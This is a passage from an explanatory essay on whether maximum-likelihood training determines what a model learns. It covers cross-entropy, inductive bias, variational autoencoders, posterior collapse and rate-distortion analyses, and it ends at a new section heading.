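# Maximum likelihood as an objective for representation learning: does the training objective determine what a model learns?

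## Maximum likelihood, learned representations and the question in dispute

Maximum likelihood is a standard method for fitting a statistical model to data. It selects the parameter values that give the observed data the highest probability. AI developers use it for pretraining, the first and most general stage of building a language model, in which they gradually adjust billions of parameters so that the model gives higher probability to a huge collection of text. People usually want the model for downstream tasks, such as answering questions, writing programs or sorting documents, rather than for the probabilities themselves. Downstream tasks are tasks that pretraining did not directly train the model to do.

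It isn't obvious why a model with a high likelihood should be useful for such tasks, or whether the training objective is the reason when it is. Researchers have argued about this since the time when the leading examples were latent-variable models, which describe each observation in terms of unobserved quantities, and several have changed their minds.

### What the loss measures

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Suppose a language has only two tokens, A and B, and a corpus of ten tokens contains seven As and three Bs. A model that always gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4 gives this corpus a probability of $0.6^7 \times 0.4^3 \approx 0.0018$. A model that uses 0.7 and 0.3 gives it about 0.0022. No other fixed split gives a higher probability, so maximum likelihood picks 0.7 and 0.3.

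With realistic amounts of text these products become extremely small, so researchers work with logarithms. The *cross-entropy loss* is the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to the data. A higher probability means a lower loss, so minimising cross-entropy on the training data is the same as maximising likelihood.

Now let $p$ be the true distribution of the data and $q$ the model's distribution. Adding and subtracting $\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$ splits the expected cross-entropy into two parts:

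$$-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)}_{\text{entropy of the data}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

The entropy is the unpredictability of the data, which no model can remove. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the expected extra loss from using the model in place of the true distribution. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the model matches the true distribution wherever the data fall.

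Suppose the next token is truly A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, while the model gives 0.6 and 0.4. In nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms:

- cross-entropy: $-0.7\ln 0.6 - 0.3\ln 0.4 \approx 0.632$
- entropy: $-0.7\ln 0.7 - 0.3\ln 0.3 \approx 0.611$
- KL divergence: $0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.6} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.4} \approx 0.022$

(The last digits don't quite add up because of rounding.) A perfect model would still have a loss of 0.611, so training can reduce only the remaining 0.022. This is one reason the losses of rather different models can look so close.

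The KL divergence also penalizes some errors much more than others. It weights each error by how often the true distribution produces the item, so the loss is infinite if a model gives zero probability to something that does occur, but only slightly higher if the model spreads a little probability over nonsense.

In practice nobody has access to $p$. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, separates three things that many expositions conflate: the true distribution of the language, the empirical distribution of the corpus, and the model. Training minimises the KL divergence from the empirical distribution to the model. But a model that only reproduced the corpus would be useless, because it would give zero probability to any new passage. Researchers therefore judge a model by its loss on text held back from training, and in most of the dispute "equal loss"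 means equal loss on this held-back text.

A real document has thousands of tokens, and a model can't store a probability for every possible document. The chain rule of probability gets around this. It rewrites the probability of a document, exactly and without any assumption about language, as a product of predictions, each one conditional on everything before it:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

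Researchers call this the autoregressive factorisation. If a model gives the tokens of a three-token document probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.2 in turn, the document has a probability of 0.0001. Its total negative log-probability is $3.00 + 4.61 + 1.61 \approx 9.21$ nats, or about 3.07 per token. So training a model to predict the next token is maximum likelihood estimation for whole documents.

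Aboulalaâ also shows that the KL divergence for documents splits in the same way, into one term per context, weighted by how often that context occurs. A kind of context that makes up a millionth of the corpus therefore has about a millionth of the weight in the loss, no matter how much anyone later cares about it.

### Representations, and how to tell whether they are useful

To predict the next token, a language model turns the context into a vector $h$, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. Each token $v$ in the vocabulary has a vector $u_v$ of the same length. The model scores each token by the inner product of $h$ and $u_v$ and converts the scores into probabilities. The vector $h$ is a representation of the context, and so are the vectors the model computes in its earlier layers. In a latent-variable model, the representation of an input is the set of hidden quantities the model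 infers from it.

*Is the Likelihood-based Deep Generative Modeling appropriate for Representation Learning?* (Tomczak, 2021) uses a definition from a 2013 review by Bengio, Courville and Vincent, in which a good representation is one that is useful as input to a supervised predictor (a model trained on labelled examples). By this definition, the same vector can be excellent for detecting the topic of a text and poor for detecting sarcasm.

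The linear probe is the test that takes the least compute. Researchers freeze the model, collect its representations for some labelled inputs, and train a linear classifier to predict the labels from them. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) calls these classifiers probes and stresses that they don't affect the model's own training. They only measure how well a flat boundary separates the classes at a given layer. Training a probe is a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a poor local solution, and a low score isn't due to a badly trained probe.

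Fine-tuning is a less strict test than a linear probe. As Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) explain in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, both methods put a new output layer on top of the pretrained network, but a linear probe trains only that layer, while fine-tuning also adjusts the network underneath. Fine-tuning, unlike a probe, can therefore rearrange information that was present in a form that a linear layer can't easily use, so a model may do badly under a probe and well after fine-tuning. Current language models can also be tested without further training, by stating the task in words, perhaps with a few worked examples, and grading the answer.

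None of these tests measures what the loss measures. The loss depends only on the model's output probabilities. Doubling every number in $h$ and halving every number in each $u_v$ leaves the inner products unchanged, so the probabilities and the loss also stay the same. That change is harmless because a linear probe can undo it, but other changes are not. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) examines small networks that produce a picture of a skull by mapping each pixel's position to its colour. One network represents the skull's left-right symmetry internally and reuses it. Conventional training usually produces a network that generates the two halves through separate, partly tangled pathways. The pictures alone give little reason to suspect this difference.

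Huszár, in the lecture slides *Representation and Transfer Learning*, makes the complaint about latent-variable models in particular. Huszár writes that "there is a mismatch" because training fits the distribution of the data, but researchers judge the result by how useful the inferred hidden variables are. Malkin (2026), in *Representation learning and evaluation*, extends the complaint to generative models in general, arguing that their representations emerge as a side effect of modelling the data and that there is usually no way to know which of many possible representations training will produce.

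The mismatch also affects tests based only on the model's outputs. Text like a law exam question may be a tiny share of the corpus, in which case the loss only weakly constrains how the model responds to it.

### Inductive bias

If many models fit the data equally well, some factor other than fit must determine which one training produces. A small curve-fitting problem shows one such factor.

Suppose there are two measurements: $y=1$ at $x=1$, and $y=2$ at $x=2$. The model is a curve $y = w_0 + w_1x + w_2x^2$, and training minimises the squared error. (If the measurement noise follows a normal distribution of fixed width, this is again maximum likelihood.) The straight line $y=x$ fits perfectly. So does every curve of the form

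$$y = x + c\,(x-1)(x-2),$$

because the added term vanishes at both measured points. At $x=3$, however, these curves give $3+2c$. The straight line predicts 3, the curve with $c=1$ predicts 5, and the loss is zero for both.

An engineer could settle on one curve by allowing only straight lines, which is a choice of architecture, or by keeping the flexible curve and adding a penalty on $w_2$, so that training bends the line only when this improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recommends the second approach on a larger scale, with high-order polynomials and a penalty that grows with the order of the term. Wilson calls the result a soft inductive bias, meaning a preference among solutions that rules none of them out.

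Or the engineer could just run gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Starting from $w_0=w_1=w_2=0$, it ends at the perfect fit nearest to that starting point, the curve with $c=3/14$, which predicts about 3.43 at $x=3$. Different starting weights would generally lead to a different curve. The loss doesn't favor this curve over the other perfect fits, and most people would have drawn a straight line instead.

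*Inductive bias* is whatever makes training more likely to reach one solution than others that fit the data equally well, including the architecture, the starting weights and the optimiser (the rule for updating the parameters). *Implicit bias* is the part that comes from the optimiser and is not written into the loss. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that when a neural network has more parameters than training examples, most of the solutions that fit those examples do badly on new ones, yet gradient-based training seems to tend towards the ones that do well.

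Different optimisers also have different biases. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained small image classifiers from the same starting weights with different optimisers. The optimiser Shampoo produced representations that occupied fewer dimensions than those from two optimisers that are more widely used.

In pretraining, inductive bias selects among models that predict unseen text equally well but may differ in how useful they are for something else. Textbooks use inductive bias to explain why a model that fits its training examples also works on new examples of the same kind, but Liu and colleagues point out that in pretraining the gap between the loss on seen and unseen data is typically small already.

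### Two accounts of what decides

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four components of any deep learning system: the architecture, the data, the objective, and the learning rule together with its starting weights. The two sides of the dispute disagree about which components matter most to what a model learns.

On the objective-centred account, the loss and the data mainly explain what a model learns. Predicting text well requires information about grammar, facts and the intentions of writers, so any training process that gets the loss low enough must learn that information. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) defend a current version of this account in *Learning is Forgetting*. They argue that training is a form of lossy compression in which models keep the information in their data that is relevant to the objective and discard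 the rest.

Changing the objective can change what a model learns. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) compared networks with the same architecture, one trained on prediction and one on classifying sentences as grammatical or not. The similarity between their corresponding hidden layers, measured as a correlation, was only about 0.08.

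On the inductive-bias-centred account, the loss allows many solutions, some useful and some not, and inductive bias explains which one training finds. Huszár moves towards this view in *Probabilistic Representation Learning*, a later version of the same lecture. He says that the pretraining loss has bad minima as well as good ones, that implicit biases play a role, and that "it's a miracle that this works".

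In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 6,000 small language models and varied the simple nonlinear functions inside them, which can be specified with 128 numbers. Functions tuned on mathematics questions did worse than the standard ones on ordinary prose and code. This is evidence that architecture affects how well a model fits a given kind of text. The study did not test downstream tasks, so it leaves open whether models that fit equally well are equally useful.

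Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, wrote the disagreement down as a pair of formulas. Their subject was contrastive learning, which trains a model to give similar representations to altered copies of the same input, but the form carries over. An objective-centred guarantee looks like this:

$$\text{downstream error} \;\le\; \mathcal{T}(\text{data and task},\ \text{pretraining loss},\ \text{size of the representation})$$

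Here $\mathcal{T}$ is a function that normally increases with the pretraining loss, so reducing the loss lowers the upper bound on the error. Saunshi and colleagues propose making $\mathcal{T}$ also depend on the class of functions that the architecture can compute. One could add the optimiser in the same way. The question is then whether the formula without these additions ever gives a useful guarantee.

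The accounts are easy to combine, and most researchers would probably accept some mixture. For example, *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained three architectures, with two optimisers each, on the same text. In every case the vectors for numbers developed the same periodic patterns, repeating every 2, 5 and 10. But the architecture and the optimiser affected how accurately a probe could read off a number's remainder after division. The shared patterns seem to come from the data and the objective, while inductive bias seems to determine whether the model arranges them in a form that a probe can use.

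The accounts differ most clearly over two models with equal loss on the same data. Such models can still make different predictions. In the two-token example, a model with probabilities of 0.789 and 0.211 has almost exactly the same cross-entropy as the model with 0.6 and 0.4, though it errs in the opposite direction. If both models reach the lowest possible loss, where the KL divergence is zero, their output probabilities must agree on inputs that occur in the data, but their representations may still differ.

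The objective-centred account predicts that two models with the same pretraining loss will be about equally useful downstream, and that their other differences will matter little. Consistent with this, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that models of quite different sizes scored about the same on 12 sets of test questions when their pretraining loss was the same. However, all the models they trained shared one corpus, tokenizer and architecture, so much of their inductive bias was the same.

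The inductive-bias-centred account predicts that models with equal loss can learn representations that differ in usefulness. Runs that differ only in random seed should usually produce similarly useful representations. Differences should appear when researchers change the architecture, the optimiser or the length of training while keeping the loss equal. If careful experiments with such changes kept finding no difference, that would be strong evidence against the account.

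## To 2018: why a high likelihood does not guarantee a useful representation

Much of the early interest in generative models came from the hope that a model able to produce realistic images would also contain a description of what is in them. Geoffrey Hinton stated the idea in the title of a 2007 paper, *To Recognize Shapes, First Learn to Generate Images*. *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* (Chen, Kingma and colleagues, 2016) described the hope that if researchers fit a model whose hidden variables had roughly the right structure, those variables would come to represent things people want to know, such as which objects are in a picture. It cited the 2013 review by Bengio, Courville and Vincent for the goal of separating the underlying causes of the data.

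*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) also gives a more formal argument. Suppose one model describes both images and their labels, and only some images have labels. The correct Bayesian prediction for a new image averages over all parameter settings, weighted by how well each explains all the data, including the unlabelled images. With enough data, and under some assumptions, the single most probable setting gives nearly the same answer. If there are no labels and no setting is more plausible in advance, the most probable setting is the maximum likelihood one. Theis and colleagues add that this can fail in practice, because the model may be wrong, the optimiser may not find the best setting, or the single setting may overfit.

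### Likelihood and sample quality

Theis and colleagues are better known for an argument that pulls likelihood apart from the quality of a model's samples. They credit it to a paper by van den Oord and Dambre from the same year. Let $p$ be a model of images with an excellent log-likelihood, and let $q$ be white noise. Build a third model that draws from $p$ with probability 0.01 and from $q$ with probability 0.99. Its log-likelihood on any image satisfies

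$$\log\big[0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)\big] \;\ge\; \log\big[0.01\,p(x)\big] \;=\; \log p(x) - \log 100 .$$

So the mixture loses at most $\log 100 \approx 4.61$ nats per image, although 99% of its samples are noise. This penalty does not depend on image size, while log-likelihoods grow with the number of pixels. Even on images of 32 by 32 pixels, two models can differ by thousands of nats. The penalty at that size is about 0.0045 nats per pixel.

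The same trick can also make a model's samples look better. If $q$ reproduces stored training images instead of noise, 99% of the samples look real, and the log-likelihood again drops by no more than 4.61 nats.

It would be easy to conclude that likelihood is a bad guide to anything practical, but Theis and colleagues show that the noisy mixture may still be a very good classifier. Given an image $x$, the mixture's prediction of a label combines the predictions of $p$ and $q$, and the weight on $p$ is

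$$\alpha = \sigma\big(\ln p(x) - \ln q(x) - \ln 99\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which is close to 1 for large positive inputs. On a real image, $\ln p(x)$ exceeds $\ln q(x)$ by a huge margin and $\ln 99$ is only about 4.6, so $\alpha$ is almost exactly 1. The mixture classifies as well as the good model does, despite its terrible samples. The argument therefore says little against likelihood as a route to useful representations. Theis and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate a generative model on the application they want it for, since success on one criterion doesn't carry over to another.

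### Latent variables and the marginal distribution

The stronger argument concerns latent-variable models. Such a model generates an observation in two steps. It first draws a latent value $z$ from a fixed or learned distribution $p(z)$, the prior, and then draws $x$ from a conditional distribution $p(x\mid z)$, the decoder. The probability of $x$ is the average over all latent values:

$$p(x) = \int p(x\mid z)\,p(z)\,dz .$$

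Huszár gives several reasons in his lectures for building models this way. One is that simple parts can produce a complicated whole: $p(x)$ can be far from normal even when $p(z)$ and each $p(x\mid z)$ are normal. Another is that data with many dimensions, such as images, often lie near a surface with far fewer, and $z$ can then act as coordinates on that surface. To get a representation of an observation $x$, one uses Bayes' rule to compute the posterior $p(z\mid x)$, a distribution over the latent values that could have produced $x$.

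Maximum likelihood adjusts the parameters to maximise $\sum_i \log p(x_i)$. The latent does not appear in this expression because $p(x)$ is already averaged over it. Two models with the same marginal distribution $p(x)$ therefore have the same likelihood on every dataset, even if their posteriors over the latent are completely different.

The freedom this leaves is very large. Take any marginal $p(x)$, and any rule $r(z\mid x)$ whatsoever for assigning latents to observations. Define a joint distribution by

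$$p(x,z) = p(x)\,r(z\mid x).$$

Summing the joint distribution $p(x)\,r(z\mid x)$ over $z$ gives back $p(x)$, since $r$ sums to one. This joint distribution is a valid latent-variable model with prior $\sum_x p(x)\,r(z\mid x)$, posterior $r$, and a decoder given by Bayes' rule. So every rule $r$, useful or not, is the posterior of some model, and all these models have the same likelihood. This holds even when $p(x)$ is the true distribution of the data, so even a perfect likelihood does not determine the representation.

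Two models can have the same likelihood even if the latent is informative in only one of them. Let $x$ be the result of a fair coin toss. In model A, the latent $z$ is itself a fair coin and $x$ copies it. In model B, $z$ is a fair coin and $x$ is a second, independent one. The probability of heads is 1/2 in both models, so both score $\log\frac12$ per observation. But $z$ determines $x$ in model A and carries no information about $x$ in model B.

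*Mutual information* puts a number on the difference. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Z) = \sum_{x,z} p(x,z)\log\frac{p(x,z)}{p(x)\,p(z)} .$$

The latent carries 1 bit about the coin in model A and 0 bits in model B, and other models with the same likelihood can give any amount in between. In a model C, where $x$ agrees with $z$ 89% of the time, the latent carries about half a bit, and the log-likelihood is still $\log\frac12$.

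In 2016, Chen and colleagues made the general point that representation learning through generative modelling is "ill-posed" without further assumptions. The proof, however, assumes that the prior and the decoder can take whatever form the rule $r$ requires, and no real model is that flexible.

### The evidence lower bound

For most interesting models the integral over $z$ is too hard to compute, so researchers maximise a lower bound on the log-likelihood. The usual method is the *variational autoencoder*, or VAE, which trains a second network, the encoder, alongside the decoder. The encoder takes in $x$ and outputs a distribution $q(z\mid x)$ that approximates the true posterior. The encoder also supplies the representation that later tasks use.

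Huszár's lectures derive the bound by starting from the log-likelihood and subtracting the encoder's error:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \log p(x) - \mathrm{KL}\big[q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big].$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so $\mathcal{L}(x)$ can't exceed $\log p(x)$. Writing the divergence as an average over $q$ and using $p(z\mid x)\,p(x) = p(x\mid z)\,p(z)$ gives

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\log\frac{p(z\mid x)\,p(x)}{q(z\mid x)}\right] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big]}_{-\text{distortion}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big[q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big]}_{\text{rate}} .$$

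This is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, and neither term requires the intractable posterior. *Distortion* is the log loss on $x$ given the latent, so it is low when the decoder can reconstruct the input. *Rate* is the extra code length needed to describe the latent for this particular $x$ using a code designed for the prior. Averaged over the data, the ELBO is minus the sum of the two.

The coin models divide the same total in different ways. If the encoder equals the true posterior in each model, the averages in nats are as follows.

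| Model | $x$ agrees with $z$ | Distortion | Rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| C | 89% of the time | 0.347 | 0.347 | 0.693 |
| B | half the time | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

Switching from the exact likelihood to the bound therefore does nothing to separate the three models.

### Why strong decoders leave the latent unused

In practice, the outcome was often worse than a tie, because training VAEs with more powerful decoders tended to produce the equivalent of model B. Researchers call this *posterior collapse*. The encoder's output matches the prior for every input, so the latent carries no information.

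Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) encountered this problem with text in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*. They wanted a single latent vector to record each sentence's global properties, such as topic and style. Their encoder and decoder were both LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network that processes a sentence word by word. The decoder predicts each word from the previous words as well as from $z$, so it can in principle represent any distribution over sentences without using $z$. With a straightforward implementation, nearly every training run brought the rate to zero and produced an ordinary language model.

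Bowman and colleagues attributed much of the collapse to the course of training. Early on, the latent is noisy and the previous words are easier to predict from, so the decoder learns to rely on them. After that, almost no gradient flows back to the encoder, and the collapsed state is stable. They tried two remedies. KL annealing starts training with a weight of zero on the rate, so that the encoder can put information into $z$ without penalty, and gradually raises the weight to one. Word dropout weakens the decoder by replacing some of the previous words with an "unknown" token.

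The remedies had only a modest effect on the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of news text. A plain language model had a negative log-likelihood of 100 on the test set. The VAE, with the full history of words available, had a total of 101, with a distortion of 99 and a rate of 2. The latent therefore lowered the distortion by 1 but added 2 to the total through the rate. Bowman and colleagues then removed the previous words, so that the decoder had to write the sentence from the latent alone. The rate rose to 15, and the VAE scored 125, against 135 for a language model that also lacked the previous words. So the latent became informative, and improved the likelihood, only when the decoder was too weak to model the text well without it. The better models of the text, at around 100, made little or no use of a latent.

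Chen and colleagues argued that the trouble isn't just the course of training, and that a strong decoder should leave the latent unused even if the optimiser finds the best possible solution. They think of the model as a code for sending data, in which the sender transmits the latent and then whatever the latent leaves unexplained. With an efficient scheme called bits-back coding, the expected length of the message is exactly minus the ELBO, and it obeys

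$$\text{expected length} \;\ge\; H(\text{data}) + \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big].$$

The first term is the entropy of the data, and the second is a penalty for an inexact encoder. If the decoder ignores the latent, the true posterior equals the prior, which an encoder can usually match exactly, so the penalty disappears. When the decoder uses the latent, the true posterior is generally a complicated distribution that the encoder only approximates, so the penalty remains. A decoder that can reach the entropy with or without the latent therefore achieves a strictly lower total by ignoring it.

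In the coin example, suppose the encoder for model C is slightly off and gives the matching latent value a probability of 0.8 where the true posterior gives 0.89. The sum of distortion and rate rises from 0.693 to about 0.727. To stay at 0.693, model B needs only an encoder that gives each latent value a probability of 0.5 whatever the input. The two models still have the same likelihood, but the bound that researchers actually maximise is now higher for model B, whose latent is empty.

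Chen and colleagues turned this problem into a way to control what the latent contains. Information that the decoder can model without the latent will stay out of it, so they limit what the decoder can model. For images, they propose a decoder that predicts each pixel from the latent and a small window of neighbouring pixels. The window is enough for texture, but the shape of an object depends on pixels far apart, so that information has to pass through the latent. They also describe the reverse arrangement, in which the decoder has only a blurred view of the whole image and the latent has to supply the fine detail. In both arrangements the objective is to maximise likelihood, and the architecture determines which kind of feature the latent represents.

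*Auxiliary Guided Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders* (2017) argues that weakening the decoder prevents researchers from using autoregressive models to their full potential. It proposes a set-up in which, in theory, even an unrestricted decoder always benefits from using the latent.

### Equal scores, different latents

Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, gave the most thorough treatment of the period. They treat the encoder as the starting point. Applied to real data, an encoder defines a joint distribution of inputs and latents, and hence a mutual information $I$ between them. They prove that

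$$H - D \;\le\; I \;\le\; R,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the data, $D$ the distortion and $R$ the rate. Both inequalities follow from the fact that KL divergences are never negative. The rate exceeds $I$ by the divergence between the encoder's overall distribution of latents and the model's prior. And $I$ exceeds $H-D$ by the average divergence between the ideal decoder for this encoder and the actual one. Adding up the two gaps gives

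$$D + R \;=\; H \;+\; \text{(prior mismatch)} \;+\; \text{(decoder mismatch)} .$$

The mutual information cancels, so the quantity that a VAE minimises measures only how well the prior and decoder fit the encoder and does not depend on how much information the encoder passes on.

With unlimited flexibility both mismatches can be zero, and the best models lie on the straight line $D = H - R$. At one end is the autoencoding limit, where reconstruction is perfect and the rate equals the entropy. At the other end is the autodecoding limit, as Alemi and colleagues call it, where the rate is zero and the decoder produces the whole distribution by itself. Every point on the line has the same ELBO. Real model families can reach only some of the possible combinations of rate and distortion. Alemi and colleagues say that the combination reached in training depends sensitively on the architecture and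 on the relative power of the encoder, decoder and prior.

Alemi and colleagues first tested this on artificial data. A hidden binary variable took one value with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. They added noise to it and recorded which of 30 bins the result fell into. This observation carried 0.5 nats of information about the hidden variable. A model trained on the ELBO matched the distribution of the data almost perfectly, but its rate was only 0.0002 nats and its latent mixed the two hidden classes. They then trained the same model to minimise distortion while keeping the rate near a target of 0.5. It again matched the data, but now its rate was 0.4999 and its latents formed two clusters corresponding to the two classes. Dozens of random starting points gave essentially the same results.

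This experiment clearly shows that a model can fit the data perfectly and still have a useless latent. The successful half is a little less clear-cut. The target of 0.5 nats came from knowing how the data were made, though Alemi and colleagues say that reasonable targets aren't hard to guess. Fixing the amount of information also doesn't determine its content. With unrestricted networks, any encoder that passes on 0.5 nats could reach the same optimum, even if it encodes something irrelevant. The encoder here had only 60 parameters and a simple mathematical form, which probably helped it capture the relevant information.

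The larger experiments used MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. Alemi and colleagues combined simple and complex encoders, simple and complex decoders and three kinds of prior into 12 architectures, and trained 209 models in all. They minimised $D + \beta R$, where $\beta = 1$ gives the ordinary ELBO and a lower $\beta$ penalises information in the latent less. The next table shows how the results for one architecture with a powerful autoregressive decoder change with $\beta$.

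| $\beta$ | Rate | Distortion | $D+R$ | What the reconstructions keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 | nothing (an 8 comes back as a 3) |
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 | the digit and the width of its strokes |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 128 | the digit and its individual style |
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | 161 | nearly every pixel |

The models in the first two rows differ by 0.3 nats in overall score, but the first has an empty latent, while the second has one that records roughly what a person would want to know about the image. Naming one of ten digits takes at most $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats, so 6.2 nats is plenty for the digit and a few broad features. More information is not necessarily more useful. The latents in the last two rows contain about twenty times as much, most of it presumably about the exact position of the ink, and those models fit the data much worse.

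The result in the second row was unusual for ordinary VAE training. With $\beta = 1$, powerful decoders generally gave empty latents, and simple decoders gave latents that recorded style as well as content. The paper's main text reports that one of the 12 architectures kept only the broad meaning, but the appendix reports that none did. The lowest $D+R$ in the study, 80.2 nats, came from a model with a rate of zero.

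Alemi and colleagues repeated the exercise on Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Fourteen models scored better than 91.2 nats (the best score was 90.37), and their rates ranged from 0.0074 to 10.92 nats. Someone choosing among these models by the likelihood bound alone could hardly have told whether the latent contained any information.

Alemi and colleagues measured rates and inspected reconstructions, but they did not train a classifier on the latents. This hardly matters for latents that carry no information, because a classifier could not extract any from them. For the rest, their labels such as "semantic encoder" are based on how the reconstructed digits looked.

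### Putting information into the objective

If the ELBO is indifferent to information, one response is to add information to the objective. Zhao, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoVAE*, did this. They start from a proof that a sufficiently flexible decoder reaches the global optimum of the ELBO with the latent unused: let $p(x\mid z)$ equal the data distribution for every $z$ and let the encoder output the prior, and nothing remains to improve. They then take the two mismatches from the previous section, put a weight $\lambda$ on the prior mismatch, and subtract a reward for mutual information with weight $\alpha$. Up to a constant, the quantity to minimise is

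$$D \;+\; (1-\alpha)\,R \;+\; (\alpha+\lambda-1)\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big],$$

where $q(z)$ is the distribution of latents pooled over the whole dataset. Setting $\alpha=0$ and $\lambda=1$ recovers the ELBO. Zhao and colleagues recommend $\alpha=0$ for simple decoders and $\alpha=1$ for powerful ones.

At $\alpha=1$ the rate vanishes from the objective. The encoder is no longer penalized for giving each input a distinctive latent, as long as all the latents together look like draws from the prior. In the coin example the pooled latents are a fair coin in all three models, so with $\lambda=1$ the totals are 0 for model A, 0.347 for model C and 0.693 for model B. The models no longer tie, and model A, which has the informative latent, scores best.

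This model scores best because it copies the input, but copying isn't always what people want from a representation. Alemi and colleagues point out that an encoder that outputs the whole input has the highest possible mutual information with it, yet has arguably done nothing meaningful. The InfoVAE objective rules out latents that carry no information about the input, but the architecture and the prior determine which of the informative ones the model learns.

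Zhao and colleagues found a second fault: the ELBO can improve while inference gets worse. Their example is a dataset of two numbers, $-1$ and $1$, with arbitrarily flexible networks. The encoder can send the two points towards opposite infinities with ever narrower distributions, while the decoder places an ever sharper spike on each. The ELBO then grows without limit, and so does the divergence between the encoder and the true posterior. In the version published in 2019, Zhao and colleagues trained small networks on these two points. Training with the ELBO pushed the latents away from the centre, as predicted, while training with their own objective with $\lambda=500$ did not. Two data points are an extreme case, but they show that the ELBO can sometimes reward a bad representation.

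### Huszár's two axes and the reply

Ferenc Huszár, a machine learning researcher now at Cambridge, made the general point in a 2017 blog post that Alemi and colleagues cite, on maximum likelihood for representation learning. *Representation Learning with Latent Variable Models* (2023) summarises his argument that, when the family of models is unlimited, achieving a high likelihood and learning a useful representation are "two orthogonal directions".

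Every possible model can be plotted as a point, with its likelihood on the horizontal axis and the usefulness of its latents for some task on the vertical axis. Training by maximum likelihood moves a model to the right. The coin models A, B and C all sit on one vertical line at the right edge, so moving right can't lead from B to A. The proof about the rule $r$ shows that the same holds for any data, so the right edge contains models of every degree of usefulness.

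VAEs nevertheless often learned useful latents. Huszár grants this in his lecture slides, where he ends the discussion of maximum likelihood by asking why VAEs find good representations at all. Most people at the time attributed this to their restricted decoders. Bowman and colleagues had already noticed that the early image VAEs used decoders that treat the pixels as independent given the latent, so the model must use the latent to reach a good likelihood.

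Suppose a dataset consists of two-pixel images, half of them all black and half all white. A decoder that treats the pixels as independent and ignores the latent can do no better than give each pixel a probability of 1/2 of being black. Its average negative log-likelihood is then $2\ln 2 \approx 1.386$ nats per image. If the latent records the colour, this falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, the entropy of the data, so maximum likelihood strongly favours an informative latent. With the same data and objective, a decoder that predicts the second pixel from the first can also reach 0.693 when the latent carries no information, so maximum likelihood no longer favours an informative one.

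In terms of the plane, a restricted family covers only some of the points, and the one furthest to the right may happen to be high up. This is a good defence of VAEs as a practical tool, but it concedes much of the objective-centred account, because the architecture now explains why the latents are useful. The likelihood still matters, since maximising it drives information into the latent in the two-pixel example, but only when an engineer has prevented the model from raising the likelihood in other ways. A guarantee of the kind that Saunshi and colleagues later wrote down would be false here unless it included a condition on the decoder.

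The restriction on the decoder also has to suit the task. Chen and colleagues' small window keeps texture out of the latent, which helps with recognising objects but would make it hard to tell silk from denim. Zhao and colleagues objected for this reason that limiting the decoder means designing the features by hand for each problem. Dissatisfaction with this was one reason researchers looked for different objectives, such as the contrastive ones that became popular after 2018. Huszár retracted part of his argument in 2023.

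The 2017 argument does not directly apply to language models, because it is about latent variables and an ordinary autoregressive model has none. Chen and colleagues gave this as the reason such models weren't popular for learning representations, though they allowed that the models' deterministic hidden units might turn out to be meaningful and useful. Unlike the latent of a VAE, a language model's hidden vector $h$ is the only route from the context to the output. If $h$ carried no information about the context, the model would make the same prediction everywhere and have a high loss. Model B, with its perfect score and empty latent, therefore has no exact counterpart among next-token predictors.

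## 2018 to 2022: other training objectives, and what their success depended on

From 2018 many researchers tried objectives other than likelihood, reasoning that if likelihood was the problem, a better objective should fix it. Most of these objectives were *self-supervised*, which means that the network learns from unlabelled data by predicting answers the data already contain. Huszár gives the example of cutting an image into tiles, shuffling them, and training a network to work out where each tile belongs. This kind of exercise is called a *pretext task*. The solved jigsaws aren't useful in themselves, but a network that can solve them may have learned something about what objects look like.

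### Contrastive predictive coding

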